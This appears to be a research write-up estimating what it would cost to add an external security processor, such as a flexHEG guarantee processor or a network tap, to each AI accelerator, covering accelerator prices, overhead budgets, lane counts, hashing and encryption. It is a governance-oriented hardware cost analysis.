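# What it costs to add an external security processor to each AI accelerator

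## What an external security processor is and how its cost is counted

An external security processor is a chip or card that sits on an AI accelerator's data links and checks, encrypts, records or blocks the traffic. Accelerators are the chips that do the computation for training and running AI models, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or rivals such as Google's TPUs. Researchers in AI governance want to add security processors so that a company or state can prove to outsiders how it uses its accelerators, or to make an accelerator stop working when its owner breaks an agreed rule. Nobody appears to sell such a device yet, so any cost estimate has to rely on the prices of its parts and of similar hardware.

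An AI server holds several accelerators, one or more ordinary processors (CPUs) that manage them, and network cards that connect the server to the rest of the data centre. Three kinds of link matter here. The host link connects the accelerator to the CPU and carries programs, instructions and data. It usually runs over PCIe, the standard connection for cards inside a computer. The network link runs to other servers through a network card, also called a network interface controller (NIC). The scale-up link, such as Nvidia's NVLink, joins accelerators directly so that a group can work almost as one chip.

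Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give speeds of 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 over PCIe for Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, and up to 100 for a modern network card. A device on the NVLink side would therefore have to carry about seven times as much traffic as one on the PCIe side, regardless of what it does with the data.

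### The flexHEG proposal

The most detailed design for such a device is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), described an auxiliary processor that decides whether a computation complies with the rules, an interlock that instructions must pass before they reach the accelerator, and sensors that disable the chip if someone tampers with it. ARIA, a British government research funder, then commissioned a three-part report. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), calls the device a guarantee processor and places it between the AI chip and the rest of the world, where it can read the information and instructions going either way.

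If two governments agreed to cap the computing power that goes into any one model, the guarantee processors in a data centre would each keep count for their own accelerators, pool the counts over encrypted links, and sign a certificate that the total stayed under the cap, without revealing the total. Guarantee processors could also enforce rules. For example, Petrie and colleagues imagine a required firmware update about every three months, with the guarantee processor blocking any accelerator whose owner skips it.

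An accelerator's maker could build all this into the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne grant that this would give the best security and the best access to data, since signals that never leave the silicon are much harder to alter. They argue for a separate part for reasons of trust and time. Accelerator designs are trade secrets, and a rival state has little reason to believe a certificate from a chip it cannot inspect. A guarantee processor can be smaller and simpler, so its designers can publish the whole design and auditors can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

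Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in checks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unmodified accelerators in frontier AI development. Changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and the older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use. A separate card could go into existing servers, and a company other than the accelerator's maker could supply it. Amazon already substitutes another manufacturer's network card in its version of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising component for a third party to modify, though they expect the big cloud companies to find the swap costly because those companies have their own network and encryption hardware.

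Because the security processor is a separate part, an operator could unplug its card and fit an ordinary one, or probe the board for the signing key. FlexHEG therefore puts the accelerator and the guarantee processor together in a secure enclosure. If the aim is only to verify past use, an inspector just needs to be able to tell that someone has opened the enclosure. To enforce rules on future use, sensors such as a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall must detect the breach and trigger a response that disables the accelerator before the intruder gains control of it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one such response, which deletes the key that the GPU needs to start up.

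### In-line or passive, FPGA or ASIC

An in-line device sits in the path of the traffic, so it can hold back or rewrite data as well as read it. The interlock in flexHEG is one example. Because all the traffic passes through it, an in-line device must both receive and send data at line rate, the full speed of the link, or it slows the accelerator down. It also adds some delay and another possible point of failure.

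A passive tap receives a copy of the traffic and cannot block it. On optical fibre this is easy in principle, because a splitter can divert part of the light without adding electronics to the live path. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note from April 2026, explains that a tap on a copper cable has to capture the signal electrically and send it out again, and that current retimers, the small chips that clean up and repeat a weakened signal, add around 60 nanoseconds each time. Links inside a server or rack are mostly copper, so on the host and scale-up links even a device that only copies traffic needs much of the hardware of one that can block it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, notes that the scale-up hardware carrying traffic between AI chips is often proprietary or shares a package with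 the accelerator, and that tapping all of that traffic would mean redesigning that hardware.

Some researchers would rather not add a security processor to each accelerator. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes using network taps, rather than a chip that both sides must trust, to capture evidence of what ran on the hardware.

The device's builder must also choose a type of chip. One option is an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a grid of logic blocks and wiring that its user configures after manufacture by loading a file, and can reconfigure later. This suits a device whose rules may change, and Petrie and Aarne also see security advantages. They say auditors can read the configuration, the chip's regular structure may make physical tampering easier to spot, and loading different but equivalent configurations makes many hidden hardware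 trojans impractical. Cankaya cites a precedent, the Infodas SDoT, a German network card for classified networks whose FPGA receives its final configuration in a secure facility after leaving the chip factory.

An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has its circuits fixed at the factory. It needs less silicon and power than a reconfigurable chip doing the same job, and each copy costs less, but there are upfront costs for the design and for the masks used to print it. If an ASIC includes a small general-purpose processor, the rules it applies can still be changed through firmware updates, but its encryption circuits can't be rewired if a flaw is found in them.

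### The cost equation

The device's cost per accelerator is the recurring cost of each unit plus a share of a one-time cost spread across all units.

> cost per accelerator = (parts + assembly and test + supplier margin + lifetime power and upkeep) ÷ accelerators served + engineering cost ÷ accelerators covered in total

"Parts" means the bill of materials, which includes the main chip, memory, circuit board, connectors and power components, each at the price the maker pays. "Lifetime power and upkeep" covers electricity, cooling and replacements for as long as the accelerator stays in use, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* puts at around three years. "Accelerators served" is the number of accelerators that share one device. "Engineering cost" is the one-off spending on design, masks, licences, testing and certification. "Accelerators covered in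 total" is the number of accelerators that all devices of that design ever serve.

To illustrate the equation with invented numbers, suppose each device costs $1,200 for parts, $200 for assembly and test, $600 for the supplier's margin, and $400 for power and upkeep, or $2,400 in total. If each device serves four accelerators, the recurring cost is $600 per accelerator. Spreading a $20 million engineering cost over 100,000 accelerators adds $200, which brings the total to $800 per accelerator.

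In this made-up case, the total rises to $2,600 if every accelerator has its own device and nothing else changes. The total is also $2,600 if the devices are still shared but the design covers only 10,000 accelerators, because the engineering share is then $2,000 instead of $200. In real designs, a device that serves four accelerators usually has to carry the traffic of all four, so it needs a bigger chip than a device that serves one.

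The maker of an external security processor pays for parts, assembly and test, and engineering. The buyer's price adds the supplier's margin, and the buyer then pays for power and upkeep. Published prices for finished products, such as network cards, are buyer's prices. They include the supplier's engineering and profit, so almost any new device would look cheap by comparison if only its parts were counted.

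The price of an FPGA includes its manufacturer's development costs, so an FPGA version counts most of the chip-design expense under parts, while a custom-chip version counts it under engineering and has a lower parts cost. Adding a development charge to a catalogue price that already includes one would count it twice. If the device replaces a network card that the server would have needed anyway, the price of that card is subtracted from the total.

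### What stays out of the count

The equation leaves out the secure enclosure, the inspectors, and the value of lost performance. None of them is negligible.

Lost performance may be the largest cost. *WADJET* (2026), a paper on an FPGA gate that authorises whole jobs before an accelerator runs them, collects the slowdowns reported for earlier security designs. ccAI, which checks and encrypts every packet in dedicated logic, adds under 6% to run time. Graviton, a design for confidential computing on GPUs, adds 17% to 33%. If an accelerator costs $40,000 (another invented figure), losing 6% of its work wastes roughly $2,400 of hardware, as much as the whole device in the example above. In some of the designs *WADJET* compares, the slowdown grows with the volume of data, while others add a fixed delay to each task, so the loss depends heavily on what the device does and what the accelerator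 is running.

Inspections are a running cost of the agreement, and that cost grows with the number of sites and visits. A tamper-evident seal is of little use unless someone checks it, and someone also has to monitor the factories that make the processors.

The enclosure is harder to set aside, because the processor may not be worth buying without a good one. A $500 processor that an operator can bypass in an afternoon gives a rival state no assurance, and a better processor does not fix that. The enclosure must also let out the accelerator's heat, which Petrie and Aarne put at up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. Repairs are awkward because ideally nobody ever opens the enclosure, and the more accelerators it holds, the more likely it is that one will fail. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, only four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140,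 the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Adapting such protection to accelerators would still mean solving the problems of size and heat. Petrie and Aarne suspect that state attackers could get through even the best existing enclosures, though they cannot say at what cost per device.

Progress since then looks slow. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a status tracker by the engineering firm Amodo Design that lists physical security as "not on track". There is no known price for an enclosure that would fit an accelerator.

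### Published estimates

Searches also found no published bill of materials or unit price for a security processor on a single accelerator. They included searches under the names of Amodo Design, which has researched network taps, and TamperSec, which works on tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware. They did not cover TamperSec's own website or the publications of ARIA and the American think tanks RAND and CNAS, so a figure may exist there.

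The proposals do contain research budgets. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme of $10 million to $100 million to develop a working flexHEG system. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends about $30 million over three years. Both figures belong in the engineering line. IFP's figure is probably a minimum for that line, because its plan is to demonstrate a mature prototype and leave the finished product to industry.

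The closest figures to a unit price are for devices elsewhere in the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway for the links between a data centre and the outside world. They expect the parts for a demonstration unit to cost less than the engineers' time to build it. Cankaya's research note puts passive-tap hardware below $10,000 a unit and, in a related estimate, uses prices of $5,000 for an FPGA and $450 for an optical transceiver. These taps monitor links that many accelerators share, so the cost per accelerator could be very small, but a tap on a link that serves only one accelerator would add its full cost to that accelerator.

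## What a frontier accelerator costs and how much extra is tolerable

The newest Nvidia accelerator on sale in late 2026 is Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Nvidia announced on 17 November that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 Vera CPUs, had shipped. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of that quarter's $115.8 billion revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Blackwell and its upgrade, Blackwell Ultra, therefore probably still account for much of the rest. Rubin's price is the better comparison for the cost of a new security processor, because the processor would arrive when Rubin or something newer is the standard purchase. Blackwell prices matter for security processors fitted to accelerators already in use.

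Nvidia does not publish prices for these products. The figures below come from research groups and from trade press reports of investment bank figures. Figures marked "own estimate" are calculations from the inputs shown.

### What buyers pay

Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge the big cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin accelerator and $5,000 for each Vera CPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. It puts the complete rack at about $7.8 million, or $108,000 per accelerator (own estimate: $7.8 million ÷ 72), almost twice the price of the accelerator alone. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, attributes $6.14 million of this to the accelerators, CPUs and memory, and the rest to switches, networking chips, cooling, power supplies and circuit boards. The total is a buyer's price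 because the $55,000 includes Nvidia's profit, though Mujtaba calls it a bill of materials.

The error in the rack price could easily be larger than the cost of a security processor. Bernstein, another investment firm, thinks Morgan Stanley used outdated memory prices. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein gets close to $7.8 million if it assumes $16.60 per gigabyte for HBM4, the stacked high-bandwidth memory inside the accelerator's package. Bernstein expects $53 per gigabyte in 2027, which would raise the rack price to as much as $9.1 million, or $126,000 per accelerator.

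Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, report that server makers have warned customers of price increases, in many cases above 15%, on systems shipped from early 2027, including those with Rubin. Adding 15% to Morgan Stanley's figure gives about $125,000 per accelerator (own estimate). This is close to Bernstein's number, but both depend on the same rise in memory prices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

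However, Nvidia halved the memory attached to the Vera CPUs because it could not get enough, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (2026). The original memory cost about $19,355 for every two accelerators, by the figures in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher*, so halving it would save roughly $4,800 per accelerator before any markup (own estimate). On balance, $108,000 is more likely too low than too high for racks delivered in 2027. A low figure makes the security processor look slightly more expensive relative to the accelerator than it is, which is the safer direction for an error.

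Estimates for Blackwell Ultra disagree even more. Morgan Stanley puts the equivalent rack, the GB300 NVL72, at about $4 million, or $56,000 per accelerator. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, from the venture capital firm Wing, cites reported prices of $6 million to $6.5 million, or $83,000 to $90,000 per accelerator. Mujtaba says GPU cost rises 57% from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, which implies a price of about $35,000 for the Blackwell Ultra accelerator alone.

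### What the accelerator costs to make

The most detailed public estimate of an accelerator's manufacturing cost is for the B200, the first Blackwell accelerator, and comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* divides the $6,400 into $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for advanced packaging, about $1,000 for units ruined during packaging, $900 for the processor silicon, and about $500 for the circuit board, power components, assembly and testing. Epoch AI used ranges for uncertain inputs, such as 40% to 70% for the share of processor dies that are usable. The estimate excludes research and development, software and networking. The B200 reportedly sold for $30,000 to $40,000.

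No comparable study of Rubin exists, and the only component figures are weaker. Digital Citizen gives $38,902 for a Superchip, a module with two Rubin accelerators and one Vera CPU, including $24,297 for memory. The memory total seems to include the HBM4 for only one of the two accelerators, because it roughly equals $4,943 of HBM4 plus the $19,355 of CPU memory. Splitting the other $14,605 between the two accelerators and adding $4,943 to each gives about $12,200 per accelerator (own estimate). This may be somewhat high because it includes the cost of the CPU's silicon.

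Nvidia's accounts offer a rough check. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the latest quarter. At that margin, a $55,000 accelerator would cost $13,900 to make. Epoch AI thinks chips have higher margins than the racks and servers Nvidia bundles them into, so the true cost would be lower. The tables below use $12,000. If HBM4 reaches $53 per gigabyte, the 288 gigabytes in each Rubin would alone cost $15,300, and the total production cost would be closer to $22,600 (own estimate).

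### What it costs installed and running

An accelerator also needs a building, cooling and a power supply. Bernstein's analysis from autumn 2025, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), estimates that a rack of 72 B200-generation accelerators costs $5.9 million, or about $82,000 per accelerator. Of that total, $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million is for physical infrastructure.

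Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* leads to a similar number. It gives $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year in operating costs for a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, and assumes the same kind of rack as Bernstein's. Wing cites 132 to 140 kilowatts for the similar GB300 rack. At that density, the site would hold about 530,000 accelerators, each accounting for $72,000 upfront and $1,700 a year (own estimate).

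For Rubin, adding Bernstein's $2.5 million of infrastructure to Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million rack gives $10.3 million, or $143,000 per accelerator. Three years of operating costs at Epoch AI's rate add $5,100, for a total of about $148,000, rounded to $150,000 in the tables (own estimate). Two more years of use would add $3,400. The infrastructure figure could introduce a larger error, because a rack that draws more power than its predecessor needs more building and cooling, and the sum may leave out some of the network between racks. Nvidia's figure for a gigawatt of capacity is $50 billion to $60 billion, well above Bernstein's $35 billion. Bernstein attributes the difference to Nvidia looking ahead to more expensive generations.

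### Rival accelerators

We found no price per chip for Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium or AMD's Instinct, the main alternatives to Nvidia. The nearest figures are for whole data centres, where AMD and Broadcom, which works with Google on TPUs, have spoken of roughly $15 billion to $20 billion in possible sales per gigawatt. Bernstein's cost breakdown implies about $20 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt for Nvidia's racks (our estimate: $35 billion × 3.4 ÷ 5.9). A data centre full of rival chips may therefore cost about the same to equip, or up to a quarter less. This doesn't give a price per chip, because a gigawatt might power many more small accelerators than large ones.

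The cost of memory gives a rough minimum for AMD's manufacturing cost. Digital Citizen says AMD's next accelerators will carry up to 432 gigabytes of HBM4. At the price per gigabyte implied by its Rubin figures, that memory would cost $7,400 per accelerator (own estimate), 50% more than the memory in a Rubin.

Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres. They pay their suppliers' margins on these chips but not Nvidia's, so their cost per chip should be closer to the manufacturing cost. The same security processor would therefore probably be a larger percentage of what they spend on each accelerator.

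### One $500 device, four percentages

Suppose a security processor costs $500 per accelerator, an invented round number. The table compares that with the accelerator's manufacturing cost, selling price, all-in cost and share of the rack price. The Blackwell column uses the B200, priced at $35,000, the middle of its reported range, and Bernstein's figures for its rack. The all-in rows include three years of operation.

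| Cost per accelerator | Rubin | $500 as a share | Blackwell (B200) | $500 as a share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manufacturing cost | $12,000 | 4.2% | $6,400 | 7.8% |
| Selling price | $55,000 | 0.9% | $35,000 | 1.4% |
| Share of the rack price | $108,000 | 0.5% | $47,000 | 1.1% |
| All-in data-centre cost | $150,000 | 0.3% | $87,000 | 0.6% |

Comparing the device's manufacturing cost with the accelerator's is the right approach for an accelerator maker deciding whether to add the device to its own product, and for anyone asking how much extra hardware the device represents. If Nvidia added $500 of parts and kept its gross margin at 74.8%, it would raise the price by about $2,000, or 3.6% of the Rubin's selling price. An outside supplier with a thinner margin would charge less for the same parts.

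The selling price suits questions about the purchase itself, such as whether a required device would tempt buyers towards a competitor's accelerator. An operator that buys whole racks would look at the rack price instead. The all-in figure is best for a government or AI developer asking how much an agreement would raise the cost of AI development, because training a model also requires a building and electricity.

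Advocates and critics could both quote this table accurately and still seem to be describing different devices, so a security processor's cost given as a percentage means little unless the writer states what it is a percentage of.

### How much extra is tolerable

Two of the proposals include a limit on added cost. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to avoid placing a "significant" burden on AI developers, which a footnote defines, as a rough guess, as a cost increase of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if developers need the device to satisfy regulations, and 20% if there is high-level buy-in. Cankaya asks that the hardware and deployment costs of network taps stay below 5%, and ideally below 1%, "relative to monitored compute".

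These are judgements, and neither source bases them on a survey of buyers or on the record of earlier security requirements. It is also unclear which cost the extra should be measured against. In their design goals, Petrie and Aarne compare the hardware's cost with the total cost of the data centre, which suggests the all-in figure. "Monitored compute" could mean the accelerators, the racks or the whole site, though Cankaya gives the estimated cost of the taps as a share of the data centre's cost.

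The burden Petrie and Aarne want to limit in the footnote includes power consumption, slower connections, false alarms, lower reliability and disruption to developers' work, as well as the device's price. If 1–2% has to cover all of this and the secure enclosure, only part of it is left for the security processor. A 1% loss of performance would be worth about as much as the ideal budget for the hardware.

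Recent price rises suggest that buyers will tolerate more than these limits when they have little choice. A 15% increase on a Rubin rack is about $16,000 per accelerator, and Shilov reports that Nvidia nevertheless raised its forecast for the next financial year. But expensive memory affects every company that buys AI hardware. A security processor required in only one country would raise costs for that country's developers but not for their foreign competitors, so the developers would have more reason to resist even a small increase. An agreement that bound all the major developers would remove much of that objection, which may be why Petrie and Aarne's guess rises so steeply with political support.

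### The budget per accelerator

The table converts the limits into dollars for one Rubin accelerator at the prices above. All the amounts are own estimates.

| Limit | Whose limit | Of manufacturing cost ($12,000) | Of selling price ($55,000) | Of rack share ($108,000) | Of all-in cost ($150,000) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | Cankaya's ideal; low end of Petrie and Aarne's typical range | $120 | $550 | $1,080 | $1,500 |
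| 2% | High end of Petrie and Aarne's typical range | $240 | $1,100 | $2,160 | $3,000 |
| 5% | Cankaya's maximum; Petrie and Aarne, if regulations require it | $600 | $2,750 | $5,400 | $7,500 |
| 20% | Petrie and Aarne, with high-level buy-in | $2,400 | $11,000 | $21,600 | $30,000 |

The all-in column is the main budget because it matches Petrie and Aarne's stated goal. It allows $1,500 to $3,000 per accelerator in typical scenarios and $7,500 under regulation. A device below $550 would meet even the 1% limit on the accelerator's selling price, so its cost would be hard to object to under any reading of the two proposals except one that compares it with manufacturing cost. At the other extreme, $30,000 is more than half the price of a Rubin, and cost would probably not stop a project with enough political support to get that budget.

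These budgets will rise and fall with the price of memory. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory grew from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% in its latest figures. If more expensive memory brings the rack to Bernstein's $9.1 million, the 1% limit on the rack share rises from $1,080 to $1,260, even if the security processor stays the same.

Less extra cost is tolerable for accelerators already in use. By the Blackwell figures, 1% of the selling price is $350, and 1% of the all-in cost is $870. An older accelerator also has fewer years left over which to spread the device's price. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts a large cloud company's cost of owning a Blackwell Ultra accelerator in a GB300 rack at $2.31 an hour, or about $20,200 a year. A $500 device adds 0.8% to that cost if the accelerator has three years left and 2.5% if it has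 one (own estimate).

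## How traffic and workload checks set the size of the chip

The budget of $1,500 to $3,000 per Rubin accelerator has to pay for a chip that keeps up with the accelerator's links. The chip's size depends on how fast data arrives and what the security processor does with each byte. Getting data on and off the chip takes a fixed amount of hardware, even if the device only forwards what it receives. The checks, which range from reading addresses to repeating some of the accelerator's arithmetic, add circuits, memory and processors.

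Nvidia usually quotes a link's speed as the sum of both directions, while network speeds cover one direction. Lockwood points out that the H100's 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink is 450 each way. A network card rated at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second reaches that speed each way. Speeds below are for one direction unless otherwise noted.

### Why an in-line device needs twice the lanes

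A fast link consists of parallel lanes. Each lane needs a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) at each end, a circuit with one transmitter and one receiver that turns the chip's data into a very fast stream of bits and back. A chip at the end of a 16-lane link therefore needs 16 SerDes.

An in-line device splits the link in two and sits at the end of both halves, so it needs 16 lanes facing the accelerator and 16 facing whatever the accelerator used to connect to, 32 in total. Even a retimer, which makes no decisions about the data, is a full receiver and transmitter back to back, according to Doubleword's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*. Lanes also take up space along the edge of a chip, which memory connections also need, so a small chip can fit only a limited number.

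A passive tap on optical fibre has to receive traffic in both directions, so it needs as many receivers as an in-line device. If the chip's receivers come paired with transmitters, the tap also takes up as many SerDes lanes and leaves the transmitters unused.

### The host-link case

The host-link case is a device on a 16-lane PCIe 6.0 connection. Nvidia describes NVLink's 3.6 terabytes per second as "over 14x the bandwidth of PCIe Gen6", which implies about 256 gigabytes per second for PCIe 6.0 in both directions combined, or 128 each way. PCIe 5.0 runs at half that speed over the same number of lanes. An in-line device needs 32 lanes for either version.

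In Nvidia's newest racks, however, the accelerator connects to its CPU through NVLink-C2C, a direct link between chips on the same board, instead of PCIe. Nvidia's specification page for Vera Rubin lists this link at 1.8 terabytes per second for each module of two accelerators and one CPU. If that bandwidth is split evenly, each accelerator gets 450 gigabytes per second each way, 3.5 times the PCIe figure (own estimate). The link also has no slot or cable where a third party could insert a card.

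*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis of the platform's hardware, says that most Blackwell accelerators go into racks of this type, although Nvidia also sells both generations in conventional eight-accelerator servers. The host-link case therefore applies to other manufacturers' PCIe accelerators and to these conventional servers, which probably hold a minority of new Nvidia accelerators.

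### The network-link case

In the network-link case, the security device sits on one 800-gigabit port. Chu and colleagues report that ConnectX-9, the network card in the Rubin rack, uses four lanes of 200 gigabits per second, so an in-line device needs eight lanes, four on each side. If the device's SerDes lanes run at only 100 gigabits per second, it needs 16.

Petrie and Aarne's favoured option, replacing the network card, changes the number of lanes the chip needs. The replacement would connect to the network on one side and PCIe on the other, so it would need four network lanes and 16 PCIe 6.0 lanes, or 20 in total (own estimate). It would need more if the server relied on the PCIe switch inside ConnectX-9, which has 48 lanes.

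Rubin has two of these network cards per accelerator, twice as many as the previous generation. Covering both takes two devices or one of double the size. A verifier who monitored only these two cards would still miss traffic through an 800-gigabit-per-second port on a separate card, which connects each tray of four accelerators to the outside world. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian news report from November 2026, notes that Nvidia raised the rack's official network bandwidth from 28.8 to 32.4 terabytes per second, counting both directions. The increase exactly matches 18 extra ports of that speed, one per tray (own estimate), so the new total probably includes them.

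### The scale-up case

Nvidia gives each Blackwell accelerator 18 NVLink ports of 100 gigabytes per second, for a total of 1.8 terabytes per second, or 900 gigabytes per second each way. *GB200 Interconnect Architecture Analysis*, by the networking supplier FiberMall, adds that each port has two pairs of wires in each direction, with each pair running at 200 gigabits per second. The 18 ports therefore have 36 lanes, which together carry 7,200 gigabits, or 900 gigabytes, per second each way, matching Nvidia's figure. An in-line device needs 72 lanes, 36 on each side.

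Rubin has 36 links instead of 18. Nvidia promised 3.6 terabytes per second per accelerator when it announced Rubin in January 2026, but its specification page now lists 3, or 1.5 each way. The reduction doesn't make an in-line device smaller, because each link runs more slowly but the device still has to connect to all of them. If Nvidia still uses two lanes per link, the accelerator has 72 lanes and the device needs 144 (own estimate).

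At their full speed of 200 gigabits per second each, those 144 lanes carry 28.8 terabits per second. Chu and colleagues give the same bandwidth for an NVLink 6 Switch, the chip that routes traffic between accelerators in the rack. Each rack has 36 of these switch chips for its 72 accelerators. Giving every accelerator its own in-line device would add 72 chips, each with the bandwidth of a switch chip, which is twice the number of switch chips in the rack now (own estimate).

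An outside supplier would also struggle to connect to the links. Chu and colleagues describe Rubin's SerDes circuits as custom and "bi-directional", so a standard part may not be able to communicate with them. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA NVLink Explained* (2025) says Nvidia's licensing programme, NVLink Fusion, includes a ready-made piece of silicon for the previous generation of NVLink that other companies can build into their chips. The supplier would need Nvidia's cooperation to use it.

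The table gives the three cases, with earlier generations for comparison. The last column is an own estimate.

| Case | Link | Speed each way | Lanes on the link | Lanes for an in-line device |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Host link | PCIe 5.0 x16 | 64 GB/s | 16 | 32 |
| Host link | PCIe 6.0 x16 | 128 GB/s | 16 | 32 |
| Network link | One 800 Gb/s port | 100 GB/s | 4 | 8 |
| Network link | Two ports, as on Rubin | 200 GB/s | 8 | 16 |
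| Scale-up | H100 | 450 GB/s | 36 | 72 |
| Scale-up | Blackwell | 900 GB/s | 36 | 72 |
| Scale-up | Rubin | 1,500 GB/s | 72 | 144 |

### Reading headers and hashing

The simplest useful check is to read the headers, the labels that networking equipment adds to each packet with its destination and the information needed to reassemble the data. A device can use headers to count traffic or block connections to accelerators outside an approved group.

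A device that keeps evidence for later also computes hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change completely if anyone alters the data. Cankaya explains that operators rarely store old headers, so if the device hashed everything on the wire, nobody could reproduce the hash later from the stored data. The device must either read the headers to separate out the contents and hash only those, or save the headers too, which roughly triples the verifier's storage.

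Both tasks take little hardware at network speeds. By Cankaya's figures, one circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash function, handles about 34 gigabits per second on an older FPGA, and the twelve circuits needed for 400 gigabits per second, plus the header-reading logic, take up less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA. An 800-gigabit link carrying traffic both ways has four times as much data and would need 48 hash circuits, while Rubin's NVLink traffic would need about 706 (own estimates: total traffic ÷ 34 gigabits per second). A custom chip would run each circuit faster and need fewer, but the ratio between the cases would stay the same.

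A verifier can avoid most of this by hashing only a random sample. Cankaya proposes sampling the traffic between accelerators because the data exchanged in training is so distinctive that a verifier can check even a few captured pieces against what the operator declared.

### Encryption

Encryption lets the security processor control who can read the data that leaves an accelerator. In flexHEG, each guarantee processor generates a secret key for its outgoing traffic and shares the key only with approved recipients. An accelerator without the key can't use the data, so the operator can't secretly add that accelerator to a training run.

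Petrie and Aarne suggest AES-GCM, a widely used method that hides data and reveals tampering. AES, the encryption part, scrambles 16 bytes at a time in a series of rounds, 14 of them for a 256-bit key. AES-GCM uses it to encrypt a running counter, which produces a stream of random-looking bytes, and then combines the stream with the data in one very quick step. The hardware can prepare the stream before the data arrives, which keeps the delay close to zero, and many circuits can work on different blocks at once. The GCM part adds a tag that the recipient uses to check that nobody changed the message. The device must never use the same key and starting value twice, because an attacker could then work out secret information.

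To gauge the cost, Petrie and Aarne count the operations AES-GCM needs for each byte. Fourteen rounds of four operations make roughly 50, and the tag takes about half as much work again, for a total of around 75. They then compare this with the H100's 1.98 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second:

> share of the accelerator's computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ operations per second

For 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink traffic, the result is 3.4%, which the paper rounds to 3%. Encrypting all traffic to and from the H100's memory, at 3,000 gigabytes per second, would take 11%. The paper gives 0.5% for PCIe, but its printed formula repeats the memory speed, which would produce 11% again. The correct PCIe speed of 128 gigabytes per second gives 0.48%, so only the formula is wrong.

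The same method gives lower percentages for newer accelerators, because their arithmetic has sped up more than their links. The figure for NVLink encryption falls from 3.4% on the H100 to 2.7% on Blackwell and 1.3% on Rubin (own estimates, using 8-bit speeds of 5 and 17.5 quadrillion operations per second for Blackwell and Rubin). But the security processor must encrypt more than three times as much data on Rubin as on the H100, so it still needs more encryption hardware.

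Petrie and Aarne's percentages, which they apply to "computing power / energy / board space", are probably too high as a measure of encryption silicon. The H100's figure counts the multiplications and additions in matrix arithmetic, while AES mostly replaces bytes using fixed tables and combines bits, which takes much simpler circuits. An AES circuit with all 14 rounds laid out in sequence can finish 16 bytes every clock cycle. At an assumed one billion cycles per second, it encrypts 16 gigabytes per second, so the number of circuits needed is the traffic divided by that rate.

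| Case | Traffic, both directions | Operations per second at 75 per byte | Share of the accelerator's 8-bit arithmetic | AES-GCM circuits needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Host link, PCIe 6.0 | 256 GB/s | 19 trillion | 0.11% of Rubin | 16 |
| Network link, 800 Gb/s | 200 GB/s | 15 trillion | 0.09% of Rubin | 13 |
| Scale-up, Blackwell | 1,800 GB/s | 135 trillion | 2.7% of Blackwell | 113 |
| Scale-up, Rubin | 3,000 GB/s | 225 trillion | 1.3% of Rubin | 188 |

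The figures in the last three columns are our own estimates. We found no published area or power figures for an AES-GCM circuit at these speeds, so we can't say how far the 3% overstates the cost. Existing products do show that the encryption hardware fits on a chip. Network cards already encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second, and Vera Rubin encrypts every link in the rack, including NVLink, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*.

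The 3% figure is too low for a whole device because it leaves out the lanes. An in-line device on Rubin's NVLink needs the connections of a full switch chip even without encryption. In the scale-up case, the lanes are therefore likely to determine the size of the chip, and dropping encryption would save less than expected from the operation counts.

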